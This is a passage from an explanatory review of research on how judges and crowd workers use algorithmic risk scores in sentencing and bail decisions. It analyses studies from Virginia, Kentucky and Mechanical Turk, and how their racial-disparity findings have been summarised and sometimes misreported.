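Some accounts presented these figures as results for the whole state. The Washington Informer newspaper reported that African Americans had been four percentage points more likely than whites to be incarcerated since Virginia adopted the tool, and had received sentences 17 percent longer. It did not mention that the numbers came from a subset of judges, and it confused a change in the racial gap with the size of the gap. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal nonprofit, opens its summary by saying that the state's system increased sentences for Black defendants, and only later connects the figures to the circuits that used the tool most.

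After adoption, young defendants' sentences rose 12 percent relative to those of older defendants. Both accounts made a similar mistake about age, describing young defendants' sentences as 12 percent longer than those of older defendants. Young defendants generally got more lenient treatment. Before adoption, 73 percent of eligible defendants under 23 went to jail or prison, compared with 79 percent of all eligible defendants.

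Other accounts were more careful. Van Dam wrote in *Megan Stevenson Releases Groundbreaking Paper on Judges’ Use of Algorithms in Sentencing* that the formula led "some judges" to impose harsher sentences on young or Black defendants. *Jennifer Doleac*, a Harvard Kennedy School talk announcement, gave both the statewide result and the increase in the courts that used the tool most.

The finding became less prominent as Stevenson and Doleac revised their work. The December 2019 abstract includes both results. In the revised abstract, they write that risk assessment "neither exacerbated nor ameliorated" racial differences, and they do not mention an increase in the most responsive courts. They also describe the override gap differently, writing that judges were more likely to follow recommendations for leniency when the defendant was white. The 2019 version had clear evidence of a gap only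 among defendants without a recommendation. The change brings the study closer to Ho's finding about low-risk defendants.

The abstract of Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 article in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* does not mention race. The article's online appendix still includes several tests of the statewide racial result, but no table on the responsive courts, which had two tables in the 2019 working paper. Researchers cut results for many reasons, including space, so the omission is not a retraction. But the 4-point and 17 percent figures come from an exploratory analysis in that working paper, and the statewide result has much more support in the published material.

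### If judges had always followed the tool

According to the published abstract, strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. Stevenson and Doleac reached this conclusion by simulating full compliance. They replaced defendants' actual sentences with scores and then ran the same triple-difference analysis.

In the main simulation of the 2019 version, every low-risk defendant got a sentence without confinement. Defendants above the cutoff got a sentence predicted only from their risk score and guidelines recommendation, so race and age could no longer affect the sentence directly. Defendants without a score kept their actual sentence. Under these rules, Black defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 3.7 percentage points relative to white defendants, compared with before the tool was adopted. Their sentences would have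 grown about 8 percent longer relative to white defendants' sentences, but that increase was not statistically significant.

The Equal Justice Initiative reports that racial disparities would have been even greater under full compliance, but it does not mention how much this depends on what counts as compliance. Diversion from prison can mean a shorter jail term instead of no confinement. When Stevenson and Doleac assumed that low-risk defendants facing prison would get 6 or 12 months in jail rather than no confinement, the racial effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant.

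The published appendix tests four definitions. The table shows how much incarceration would have risen under each for Black defendants relative to white ones, and for defendants under 23 relative to older ones. Under all four, low-risk defendants whose guidelines recommended jail get no confinement.

| Low-risk defendants facing prison get... | Higher-risk defendants get... | Black, relative to white | Under 23, relative to older |
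|---|---|---|---|
| No confinement | Their actual sentence | +3.4 points | +12.1 points |
| 12 months in jail | Their actual sentence | −0.2 | +7.6 |
| No confinement | The average for their score and recommended sentence | +1.2 | +15.8 |
| 12 months in jail | The average for their score and recommended sentence | −2.3 | +11.4 |

None of the racial estimates for incarceration is significant at the 5 percent level, with standard errors between 1.6 and 1.9 points. But the relative increase in sentence length of about 17 percent under the first definition is significant. The third definition most closely resembles the main simulation from 2019, but its estimate is only a third as large.

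Replacing release with jail for defendants below the cutoff lowers the estimated racial gap by about 3.6 points, whichever rule applies above the cutoff. White defendants are more likely to be low risk, so they benefit most when a low score means going home and lose most of that advantage when it means a year in jail. The same gap in scores can therefore have very different consequences, depending on how much lighter the sentence is below the cutoff.

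Giving higher-risk defendants uniform sentences lowers the racial estimate by about another 2 points, because judges can no longer override the score more often for white defendants. The same rule raises the estimate for young defendants by almost 4 points, because it removes the leniency judges had been showing them.

Incarceration could fall for Black defendants even while rising relative to white defendants. Under the first definition, the incarceration rate for all eligible defendants would have fallen by about 19 percentage points. Given the racial difference of 3.4 points, that is a fall of roughly 18 points for Black defendants and 21 for white defendants. Someone who cares mainly about the number of Black people in jail might prefer this outcome, while someone who cares mainly about equal treatment might not.

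The effect on young defendants is large under every definition. In the 2019 simulation it was about 16 points, roughly four times the increase that occurred when judges could depart from the tool. Stevenson and Doleac explain that following the score would have changed less for Black defendants than for young ones because judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white ones before the score was adopted.

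## How crowd workers adjust a predicted risk

Virginia's court records show what judges did with a risk score, but not what they would have done with the same defendants without one. Experiments can get closer to an answer by randomly assigning people to see the same defendant's profile with or without a score. Most of these experiments use crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online and are much easier to recruit than judges.

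*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes the best-known experiment on how crowd workers adjust a predicted risk. Green and Chen ran it over a week in June 2018 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for crowd work.

### A score, 500 defendants and 554 workers

Green and Chen first built a risk score from US Justice Department records of felony defendants arrested in large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. They kept the 47,141 Black and white defendants whom courts had released before trial. About 30 percent of these had missed a court date or been arrested again while waiting for trial. They trained a machine-learning model to predict either event from age, type of offense, prior arrests, prior convictions and past failures to appear, but not race or gender. The model had an AUC of 0.67, similar to that of the tools courts use, and was well calibrated for both races.

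They then picked 500 defendants who were not in the model's training data, 303 of them Black and 197 white. Each worker read short profiles of 25 of them and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested, in steps of ten percentage points. The profiles included race and gender as well as the five facts in the model, because a judge would know both. Of the 554 workers who passed the attention and comprehension checks, 304 also saw the model's prediction, rounded to the nearest ten percent. The other 250 were a control group. About four in five workers were white.

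Workers earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy. The reward for each estimate was:

*Reward = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested, and 0 otherwise. Workers earn the most on average under this rule by giving their honest estimate. Someone who believes the risk is 30 percent can expect a reward of 0.79 for answering 30 percent, 0.75 for answering 50 percent and 0.70 for answering zero. But a perfect reward of 1 was worth only eight cents, so workers lost very little money by answering carelessly.

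### How far the score moved the estimates

Green and Chen measured the score's influence on the estimates for each defendant:

*I = (t − c) / (r − c)*

- *c* is the control group's average estimate for the defendant.
- *t* is the average estimate of the workers who saw the score.
- *r* is the score itself, meaning the model's predicted risk.

An influence of 0 means that seeing the score did not change the average estimate, and an influence of 1 means that the average moved all the way to the score. Because workers were randomly assigned to see the score or not, *t* − *c* estimates the effect of seeing it. This is the closest the experiment comes to measuring the net effect of adopting a risk assessment, though it measures changes in workers' estimates rather than in judges' sentences.

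The score's average influence was 0.61. When the score was below the control group's estimate, its influence was almost the same for Black and white defendants. When the score was above that estimate, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants.

Suppose the control group estimates a 40 percent risk for a Black defendant and a white defendant, and both have a score of 50 percent. Workers who see the score will on average put the Black defendant's risk at 40 + 0.68 × 10, or 46.8 percent, and the white defendant's at 40 + 0.54 × 10, or 45.4 percent. Green and Chen describe the score's influence as 25.9 percent stronger for Black defendants, but in this example the difference is only 1.4 percentage points. Since workers answered in steps of ten, the same difference would result if one worker in seven chose the next step up for the Black defendant but not for the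 white one.

The evidence for this gap is fairly weak. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.25, and the gap appeared only when the score was about ten points above the control group's estimate. In percentage points, seeing a higher score raised estimates by 7.5 for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.076). The difference became significant when Green and Chen analyzed each worker's prediction separately, but predictions about the same defendant are not independent.

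The influence measure is also noisy when the score is close to the control group's estimate, because it divides by the difference between them. Only about 12 control workers rated each defendant. Suppose the score is 50 percent, workers who see it answer 46 percent, and the control average should be 40 percent. The influence is then 0.6, but if the control average comes out at 43 percent by chance, the influence drops to 0.43. Green and Chen left out 112 defendants for whom the difference was less than five points, but many of the rest were not far above that limit. There is no obvious reason for this noise to favor one race, but it makes the exact size of the gap unreliable.

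Green and Chen also ran a regression to see which facts about a defendant predicted the score's influence. Among defendants whose score was above the control group's estimate, the score influenced workers more when the defendant was Black, even after adjusting for criminal record and type of offense. This is the experiment's main evidence that workers reacted to race itself.

### Overrides above and below the score

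Green and Chen's other analysis takes the score as its starting point and counts how often workers overrode it.

| Worker's estimate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Above the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Same as the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Below the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

On average, workers went 2.4 percentage points above the score for Black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants.

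The table compares all Black defendants with all white defendants, whatever their scores and records, so it cannot show whether workers added risk because a defendant was Black. When Green and Chen controlled for the score and for the other characteristics of defendants and workers, race did not significantly predict whether workers went above the score. Workers were more likely to do so if the defendant was young, faced a violent charge, had more prior arrests and convictions, or had failed to appear before.

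The model had already used all of these facts. Suppose a man with six prior convictions has a score of 50 percent but would have scored 30 percent with a clean record. A worker who sees the 50 percent and raises it to 60 percent because of the six convictions has counted them twice.

Double counting creates a racial gap in overrides because records differ by race. The Black defendants in the experiment averaged 4.2 prior arrests, and the white defendants averaged 2.4. Thirty-three percent of the Black defendants had failed to appear before, compared with 19 percent of the white defendants. To use hypothetical rates, if workers went above the score for 40 percent of people with a past failure to appear and 20 percent of people without one, regardless of race, they would do so for about 27 percent of the Black defendants and 24 percent of the white defendants. The difference in past failures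 to appear would then account for almost three of the eight points in the table, and prior arrests and convictions could add more.

In one regression, race predicted how far a high score raised workers' estimates, though this result covers only some of the defendants. In the other, race did not significantly predict whether workers went above or below the score, but that doesn't prove it had no effect on overrides. The evidence that workers reacted again to the criminal record is stronger, since prior convictions mattered in both regressions.

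Seeing the score can lower workers' estimates of a defendant's risk even when those estimates stay above the score. If the control group estimates a 60 percent risk, the score is 40 percent and workers who see it answer 48 percent, they have overridden the score upward by eight points, but seeing it has lowered their estimate by 12 points. Workers who move only partway toward a score will end up above it whenever their own estimate would have been higher. If workers without a score tend to overestimate risk more for Black defendants than for white defendants, there can be an override gap even though seeing the score has reduced the racial difference in estimates.

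### Better estimates for both races

Seeing the score made workers more accurate. The table shows the average reward and the false positive rate. An estimate of 50 percent or more counts as a prediction of a missed court date or arrest.

| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Workers with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

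Black and white defendants benefited about equally by this measure. Seeing the score narrowed the difference in average reward between unaided workers and the score alone by 59 percent for Black defendants and 60 percent for white defendants. In the same comparison, the difference in false positive rates narrowed by about 39 percent for both groups. Workers who saw the score still had a false positive rate of 18.3 percent for Black defendants and 9.0 percent for white defendants. Part of such a gap can come from different rates of recorded violations, as an earlier section explained.

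Workers would have done better to copy the score, but few did. Among the 156 who described their method, 79 started from the score and adjusted it, 58 formed their own view first, 10 copied the score and 9 ignored it. Those who copied it had the highest average reward, but copying the score for all 25 defendants would have earned a typical worker only about four cents more, so workers had little financial reason to give up their own judgment.

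Workers were also bad at judging their own accuracy and the score's. More confident workers did slightly worse, and workers' opinions of the score's accuracy had no clear relationship to how accurate it had been on the defendants they saw. Green and Chen take this as a warning to courts that rely on judges to notice a tool's mistakes. The concern is fair, but these workers did not find out what had happened to the defendants, so it is hard to see how they could have judged accuracy well.

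### Changing how workers see the score

In March 2019 Green and Chen ran a larger experiment to find out whether a different presentation would help. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, report results from 1,156 workers who each assessed 40 defendants, drawn from a new pool of 300. One group saw no score and another saw the score as a plain number. The remaining workers were split among four other versions:

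- The answer form was already filled in with the score, and workers could change it.
- Workers gave their own estimate first, then saw the score and answered again.
- The score came with a list of the facts that had raised or lowered it most.
- Workers learned after each answer whether the defendant had really missed court or been arrested.

The racial gap in influence was larger this time. When workers saw the score as a plain number and it was higher than the unaided estimate, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. In the earlier example, with an unaided estimate of 40 percent and a score of 50 percent, the final estimates would average 45 percent for Black defendants and about 41 percent for white defendants.

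The table compares this plain version with the two that changed the results most. The influence gap is the score's influence for Black defendants minus its influence for white defendants, in cases where the score was above the workers' unaided estimate. The override difference is how much further above the score the workers' predictions were, on average, for Black defendants than for white defendants.

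| Version | Average reward | Influence gap | Override difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain number | 0.774 | 0.38 | 2.3 points |
| Own estimate first | 0.782 | 0.07 | 0.6 points |
| Outcome shown after each answer | 0.751 | 0.38 | 4.1 points |

Asking workers for an estimate first gave the most accurate answers and the smallest racial gaps. Part of the fall in the influence gap may come from how Green and Chen measured it. In the other versions, they compared each answer with the average estimate of workers who saw no score. In this version, they compared it with the same worker's first answer, which is much less noisy. If workers already gave Black defendants higher estimates in their first answers, this measure would not count that difference as influence. The override difference fell by about three quarters, which is better evidence that asking first helped because this measure uses the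 same comparison with the score in every version.

The list of facts was supposed to prevent double counting by reminding workers that the model had already used the criminal record. But workers still raised their predictions further above the score for Black defendants than for white ones, and the difference was statistically significant.

Showing workers the outcomes backfired, leaving them no more accurate than workers without a score. A defendant either violates the terms of release or doesn't, and after seeing the first outcome many workers began answering zero or 100 percent. The share of estimates matching the score fell from 43 percent on the first defendant to an average of 26 percent on the rest. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, also found that feedback made people rely less on a model. In one comparison among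 their 493 workers, the share of predictions agreeing with the model fell from 76 to 66 percent. The researchers did not test whether the effect differed by race.

The figures from Green and Chen's second experiment are raw averages and do not separate race from criminal record. Black and white defendants' records also differed more than in the 2018 pool. Half of the Black defendants in the new pool had a prior conviction, compared with a quarter of the white defendants, and 40 percent of the Black defendants had violated the terms of release, compared with 21 percent of the white defendants. In the 2018 pool, the violation rates were 31 percent for Black defendants and 27 percent for white defendants. The increase in the influence gap from 0.14 to 0.38 could therefore partly reflect a different set of defendants. The gap runs in the same direction in both experiments, but we cannot tell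 from the second how much of it is a reaction to race.

Another 732 workers estimated whether people would fail to repay loans. The loan data did not include race, so this part could not measure racial gaps. The versions affected accuracy in much the same way. Workers were most accurate when they estimated first and least accurate when they saw outcomes.

### From estimating risk to deciding on release

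A judge has to estimate a risk and decide what to do about it. Two judges who agree that a defendant has a 40 percent chance of missing court may disagree about whether to detain him, because a detained defendant can lose his job and have a harder time preparing a defense. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether seeing a score changes how much weight people give to risk in this decision.

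Green and Chen recruited 2,140 workers in May 2020. Of these, 1,040 considered defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans. About three quarters made yes-or-no decisions, and the others estimated risk. Within each group, some saw a risk score and some did not. Green and Chen had different people decide and estimate because asking people to estimate a risk would itself draw their attention to it. They used the average estimate from the workers who estimated risk as a stand-in for what the decision-makers believed about the same defendant.

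A regression then related detention to this perceived risk, measured in units of ten percentage points:

*Without the score: log-odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60 × perceived risk*

*With the score: log-odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87 × perceived risk*

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of detention to the chance of release. The line is steeper with the score, so detention depends more on perceived risk. At a perceived risk of 30 percent, these equations give a detention rate of 28 percent without the score and 22 percent with it. At a perceived risk of 60 percent, the rate is 70 percent without the score and 79 percent with it.

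A steeper line can widen a racial gap even when workers treat Black and white defendants with the same perceived risk alike. Suppose workers think one group has a risk of 35 percent and another a risk of 45 percent. Under the equations, this ten-point difference becomes a gap in detention of about 15 points without the score and 21 points with it. In the experiment, workers without a score perceived an average risk of 42 percent for Black defendants and 38 percent for white defendants.

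When workers saw the score, the detention rate fell from 38.7 to 35.9 percent for white defendants and from 47.7 to 45.5 percent for Black defendants, which widened the gap from 9.0 to 9.6 percentage points. Green and Chen also report an overall gap that grew from 8.8 to 10.4 points. These figures probably differ from the first pair because they give equal weight to each decision instead of each defendant. Green and Chen report no significance test for either increase.

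The study's headline figure, a 1.9-point increase in the racial gap in detention, comes from a simulation by Green and Chen. The simulated gap was 5.6 points if the score changed only workers' estimates of risk, and 7.5 points if it also changed the weight they gave to risk. The 1.9 points are therefore the estimated effect of the change in weight alone, not the difference between workers with and without a score.

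This conclusion assumes that the average estimate represents individual workers' beliefs equally well with and without the score, which may not be true. Workers who don't see a score probably disagree more about a given defendant than workers who see the same score. The average is then a less accurate measure of what each of them believes, and their decisions will look less closely tied to risk. The line could therefore look steeper with the score even if nobody gave risk more weight. Green and Chen say that their data rule out greater confidence in the estimates as an explanation, but this does not rule out greater agreement among workers.

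The loan results are harder to explain this way. Seeing the score lowered the perceived risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 percent, yet workers rejected slightly more applications (23.1 percent, up from 22.1, not a significant change). They seem to have become more cautious at every level of risk. In both settings, workers who had seen a score were less likely to say that such decisions should depend on risk, so they apparently did not notice the change.

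### Crowd studies that found little racial difference

Other experiments suggest that crowd workers are not always harsher toward Black defendants, even when a profile mentions race. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) contrasts Green and Chen's results with an earlier study by Dressel and Farid, who did not find that a defendant's race influenced people's predictions. Participants in the earlier study saw no risk score, so it could not have found bias in how people use one.

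*The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement* (Duan, Ho and Yin, 2022) reports two experiments with defendant profiles from the COMPAS data. In the first, 949 workers judged defendants from a set in which Black and white people had reoffended at nearly the same rate. Workers who received no feedback were about one percentage point more likely to predict reoffending for Black defendants than for white ones. The set also contained 27 pairs of profiles that were identical except for race, and the difference within these pairs was also about one point. But each worker judged both profiles in two of the pairs, and workers who noticed the match may have deliberately answered consistently.

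Some workers also saw a model's prediction after giving their own estimate. Seeing it did not significantly change the racial difference, either in the first experiment or in a second with 910 workers and a set of defendants in which the Black defendants had reoffended more often. These results are compatible with Green and Chen's, despite the apparent conflict. Duan and colleagues always asked for an estimate first, as did the version with the smallest racial gaps in Green and Chen's second experiment. Unlike Green and Chen, they had also constrained their model to have similar false positive rates for both races.

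Duan and colleagues did find a large racial difference on 17 profiles chosen in advance. In earlier research, Black and white participants had strongly disagreed about these defendants, with each group more lenient toward defendants of its own race. The new workers, most of whom were white, were much more likely to predict reoffending for the Black defendants than for the white ones. This gap was smaller when workers saw the constrained model's prediction than in several other versions of the task, such as one that showed what previous workers had said. But the study reported no significant difference from workers who got no feedback, so it is not clear that showing the prediction was better than showing nothing. Because there were only seven Black and ten white defendants, other facts in their profiles could also explain some of the gap.

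Crowd workers sometimes pay little attention to a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people changed their prediction in only 7 percent of cases after seeing a model's advice. If people rarely respond to a score, they have fewer chances to respond to it in a biased way.

### Whether judges react the same way

Judges have training, more information and the defendant in front of them, while the crowd workers spent about 20 minutes on 25 short profiles. Some of these differences could make a judge's use of a score less biased than a worker's, and others could make it more biased. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than one in ten judges thought a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could, so judges may give a score less weight than workers did. But judges also see a defendant's face and name, which make race harder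 to ignore than when it is only a word in a profile.

In *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2020) call Mechanical Turk experiments "no substitute for in situ evaluations" and recommend using them to identify problems to look for in practice. Double counting is worth looking for because judges normally see the criminal record along with the score. But it is unlikely to explain everything judges do, since a racial gap in sentences remained in Virginia after Stevenson and Doleac adjusted for the recommended sentence and a second score with a much fuller criminal history.

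The closest test with judges varied the defendant's wealth instead of race. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to choose probation, jail or prison for an imaginary drug offender (*Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*). The previous section mentioned this experiment. Each judge read one of four versions of the case, which differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively well off and whether the file included a risk assessment. The table gives the probability of jail or prison, from Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*.

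| | Poorer defendant | Richer defendant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk assessment | 45.8% | 59.5% | −13.7 points |
| With risk assessment | 61.2% | 44.4% | +16.8 points |

Judges were more lenient toward the poorer man when they had no risk assessment, but more lenient toward the richer one when they had it, even though the assessment was identical. Skeem and colleagues suggest that judges may see a hard life as a partial excuse when they think about blame, but as a danger sign when they think about future crime. Reading a risk assessment could shift their attention from blame to future crime. Green and Chen later reported a similar shift among crowd workers, who seemed to give risk more weight once they had seen a score.

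The size of the reversal is uncertain. With about 85 judges per version, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the 30-point swing is 10 to 50 points. The researchers deliberately wrote a borderline case, in which a defendant of moderate to high risk could reasonably have received either probation or incarceration. They warn that the effect may be smaller in a real courtroom, where judges have much more information.

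Race also may not work like poverty. Youth seems a better match, since youth and poverty both reduce blame but raise risk, and young defendants in Virginia lost some leniency after judges began using the tool. Judges there were already harsher toward Black defendants before they had a score, so Black defendants had no comparable leniency to lose. A score could still lead judges to give more weight to criminal records, which would affect Black defendants more.

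An experiment with 83 law students, which Green and Chen cite in their 2021 study, is consistent with the judges' results. The students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence when they saw a risk assessment, and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. But the students could have done this because the assessment changed their beliefs about the two defendants, even if it didn't change how much they cared about risk.

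Researchers have also run a randomized trial in a working court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial score, in some cases and not in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) sets out a method for analyzing the trial, including a test of whether the score made decisions fairer. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whose review covers analyses of the trial from 2023 and 2025, judges followed the PSA's recommendation about 70 percent of the time when they had it. Their false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly from those in cases without it, across race and gender.

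The trial is much more realistic than any of the crowd experiments, but its 1,891 cases are too few to rule out the effects they found. For an outcome that occurs in 30 percent of cases, the score's effects on Black and white defendants would have to differ by about eight percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, even if half of the defendants were Black. The racial effects in Green and Chen's experiments were mostly between one and four points.

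How researchers run a trial may also affect how judges respond to risk scores. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) criticizes studies that treat a judge's willingness to follow a score as a fixed trait. A judge who gets a score in every other case might pay it more attention than one who gets it every time. The judge might also start applying the score's logic to cases without one, which would make decisions with and without the score more alike and cause the trial to underestimate the score's effect.

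## How differences between judges and agencies change the result

A risk assessment can widen the racial gap across a state even if each judge treats defendants with the same score alike, regardless of race. Judges follow recommendations at very different rates, and Black and white defendants often live in different places, so they appear before different judges. If the judges who see more Black defendants follow lenient recommendations less often, white defendants receive more of the leniency.

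The table illustrates this with invented figures for two courts. Every defendant has the same low score, and a new tool recommends releasing all of them without bail.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Released before the tool | Released with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court A | 80 | 20 | 30% | 60% |
| Court B | 20 | 80 | 30% | 40% |

Before the tool, both courts released 30 percent of each group. With it, they release 56 of the 100 white defendants (48 in Court A and 8 in Court B) and 44 of the 100 Black defendants (12 in Court A and 32 in Court B). The racial gap in release rates grows from zero to 12 percentage points, although neither court distinguishes between Black and white defendants and the release rate rises for both groups.

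As long as each court changes its treatment of both groups by the same amount, the general rule is:

*Change in the gap = (share of white defendants in Court A − share of Black defendants in Court A) × (rise in Court A − rise in Court B)*

In this example, that is (0.8 − 0.2) × (30 − 10), or 12 points. The gap would not change if the two courts responded equally, or if both groups were split between them in the same proportions. If Court B had responded more than Court A, the tool would have favored Black defendants.

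A researcher who compares defendants within each court will find no racial gap here, while one who compares all defendants in the state will find a 12-point gap. Both are right, because the first measures the override gap and the second measures the net effect of adoption.

A tool could also narrow the racial gap if some courts are already harsher than others. Suppose Court A had been releasing 50 percent of defendants and Court B only 30 percent. The state would have had a 12-point gap before the tool, and the gap would disappear if both courts always followed the recommendation. Research by Feigenberg and Miller suggests that this starting point is realistic, at least in the American South, where racially mixed jurisdictions punish similar cases more harshly than racially homogeneous ones. But a common recommendation can even out the courts only if the harsher ones follow it.

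### Kentucky's recommendation against money bail

Kentucky introduced recommendations into its bail system without changing its risk scores. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of the scores.

Money bail is a sum that defendants must post to leave jail before trial. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail because he could not pay $7,500. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so defendants who lack the money cannot pay a company a fee to post it for them.

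Judges in Kentucky usually set bail over the phone within 24 hours of the arrest. An officer from the state's pretrial agency describes the case, and the judge decides in a few minutes. From March 2011 to June 2013, officers scored each defendant with the same 12 yes-or-no questions, worth up to 24 points. A pending case added seven points and a prior felony conviction added one. Judges heard only whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

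In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

The law recommended release without money bail ("lenient bail") for low- and moderate-risk cases, which made up about 90 percent of the total. Judges had been granting it in only 32 percent of cases. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to recommend lenient bail for scores below 4 instead of below 14.

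Albright used the same difference-in-differences method that Stevenson and Doleac used in Virginia, comparing the change in lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, or about 50 percent, from a starting rate of 31 percent. For most individual scores, the increase was between 10 and 20 percentage points.

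Some of this increase may have come from the law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which had been optional, rather than from the recommendation. To estimate how often judges had already been using the risk level, Albright compared defendants on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Defendants just on the low-risk side were more likely to get lenient bail than those just on the moderate-risk side, by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the label has the same effect whenever judges use it, they had been using it in about 80 percent of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9).

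After allowing for the other 20 percent, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff. Only about 16 percent of defendants just above the cutoff got lenient bail, so this is a relative increase of 30 to 40 percent. Among people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors, the rate also rose by about 15 points, from 66 percent. Judges had little need of a tool to identify these people as low risk, which makes it more likely that the recommendation, rather than new information about risk, caused the rise.

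### White defendants gained more from the same recommendation

The April 2025 version of Albright's study has no analysis by race. The most recent race estimates come from the March 2024 version, in which Albright analyzed 119,427 cases with white defendants and 22,662 with Black defendants. Brackets in the table show 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
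|---|---|---|
| Average risk score | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Lenient bail before the law | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Increase from the recommendation | 17.5 points (13.4 to 21.6) | 9.4 points (2.1 to 16.7) |

The estimates adjust for the exact risk score, so differences in scores between Black and white defendants do not explain why lenient bail increased more for white defendants. Before the law, judges gave lenient bail to both groups at similar rates. Afterward, a gap of about 10 percentage points opened among low- and moderate-risk defendants. No consistent gap appeared among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

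If judges had always granted lenient bail when it was recommended and required money bail from everyone else, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because more of them were rated high risk. The actual difference was 9.3 points, so judges' departures from the recommendation nearly tripled the gap.

The direction of the result is clearer than its size. Albright estimates that the two increases differ by 8.0 points, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 15. The data cover less than three months before the law took effect, and only about a tenth of all cases were high risk. The comparison group of Black high-risk defendants from that period therefore probably contained only a few hundred people.

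Most of the difference came from variation between judges. When Albright accounted for differences in how much each judge responded to the law, the 8-point difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. This resembles the two-court example. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5 percent of defendants were Black, but in a handful of others, more than 30 percent were.

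Albright also compared 114 judges who had each made at least 50 bail decisions before and after the law. Judges with a higher share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Their use of lenient bail rose by about 4 percentage points less for each 10-point difference in that share. A judge whose defendants were 30 percent Black would therefore increase their use of lenient bail by about 10 points less than a judge whose defendants were 5 percent Black. That difference is large compared with the average increase of 15 points.

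The remaining quarter of the gap, about 2 points, could come from judges treating Black and white defendants differently, or from chance. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites a 2019 paper by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and that judges also overrode them more often for Black defendants. The 2024 estimates allow a smaller role for this unequal treatment but do not rule it out.

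In Virginia, differences between judges explained only a little of the racial gap in sentence length. The possible increase in racial disparity there appeared in the courts that responded most to the score, whereas Kentucky's gap grew because the courts with more Black defendants responded less to it. Plea bargaining might explain the result in Virginia but cannot explain the one in Kentucky, where prosecutors do not review a case before the judge first sets bail.

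As Albright revised the study, the estimated effect of the recommendation on defendants near the cutoff fell from about 50 percent in March 2024 to 40 percent in November 2024, and then to between 30 and 40 percent. This is partly because Albright better separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the rule that made judges consider risk levels. The smaller figures matter little for judging whether the law as a whole widened the racial gap, since the law introduced both the recommendation and the rule. The race estimates appear in a working paper but not in its later version, so they deserve less weight than the main result.

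### Why summaries of the earlier Kentucky study disagree

The economist Megan Stevenson had already studied the Kentucky law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), but later accounts of her findings on race conflict. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release. Fogliato and colleagues cite the study as evidence that differences in compliance can widen the gap between Black and white defendants. But according to Albright, Stevenson found no remaining change in racial disparities after allowing each circuit court to have its own trend over time.

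The two-court example shows how both descriptions can be accurate. Judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient after the law, so the statewide racial gap grew. When Stevenson accounted for each court's own trend, that growth disappeared. The adjustment shows where the extra disparity came from, but a Black defendant in a court that ignored the recommendation still missed out on the leniency.

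The studies also measure different outcomes. Albright counts bail decisions, while Stevenson also measures whether defendants got out of jail. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law. Actual release rose much less, by 4 points for low- and moderate-risk defendants (from 63 to 67 percent), according to Stevenson and Doleac's brief for the American Constitution Society. Presumably, many of the people who no longer had to post money could have paid it.

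The racial gap in actual release may therefore have grown much less than the gap in bail decisions. If about 4 in every 15 additional lenient decisions freed someone who would otherwise have stayed in jail, Albright's 8-point difference would shrink to about 2 points in release. It would be even smaller if Black defendants had more trouble paying, because lenient decisions would then free a larger share of them. These are rough calculations that combine two studies with different samples.

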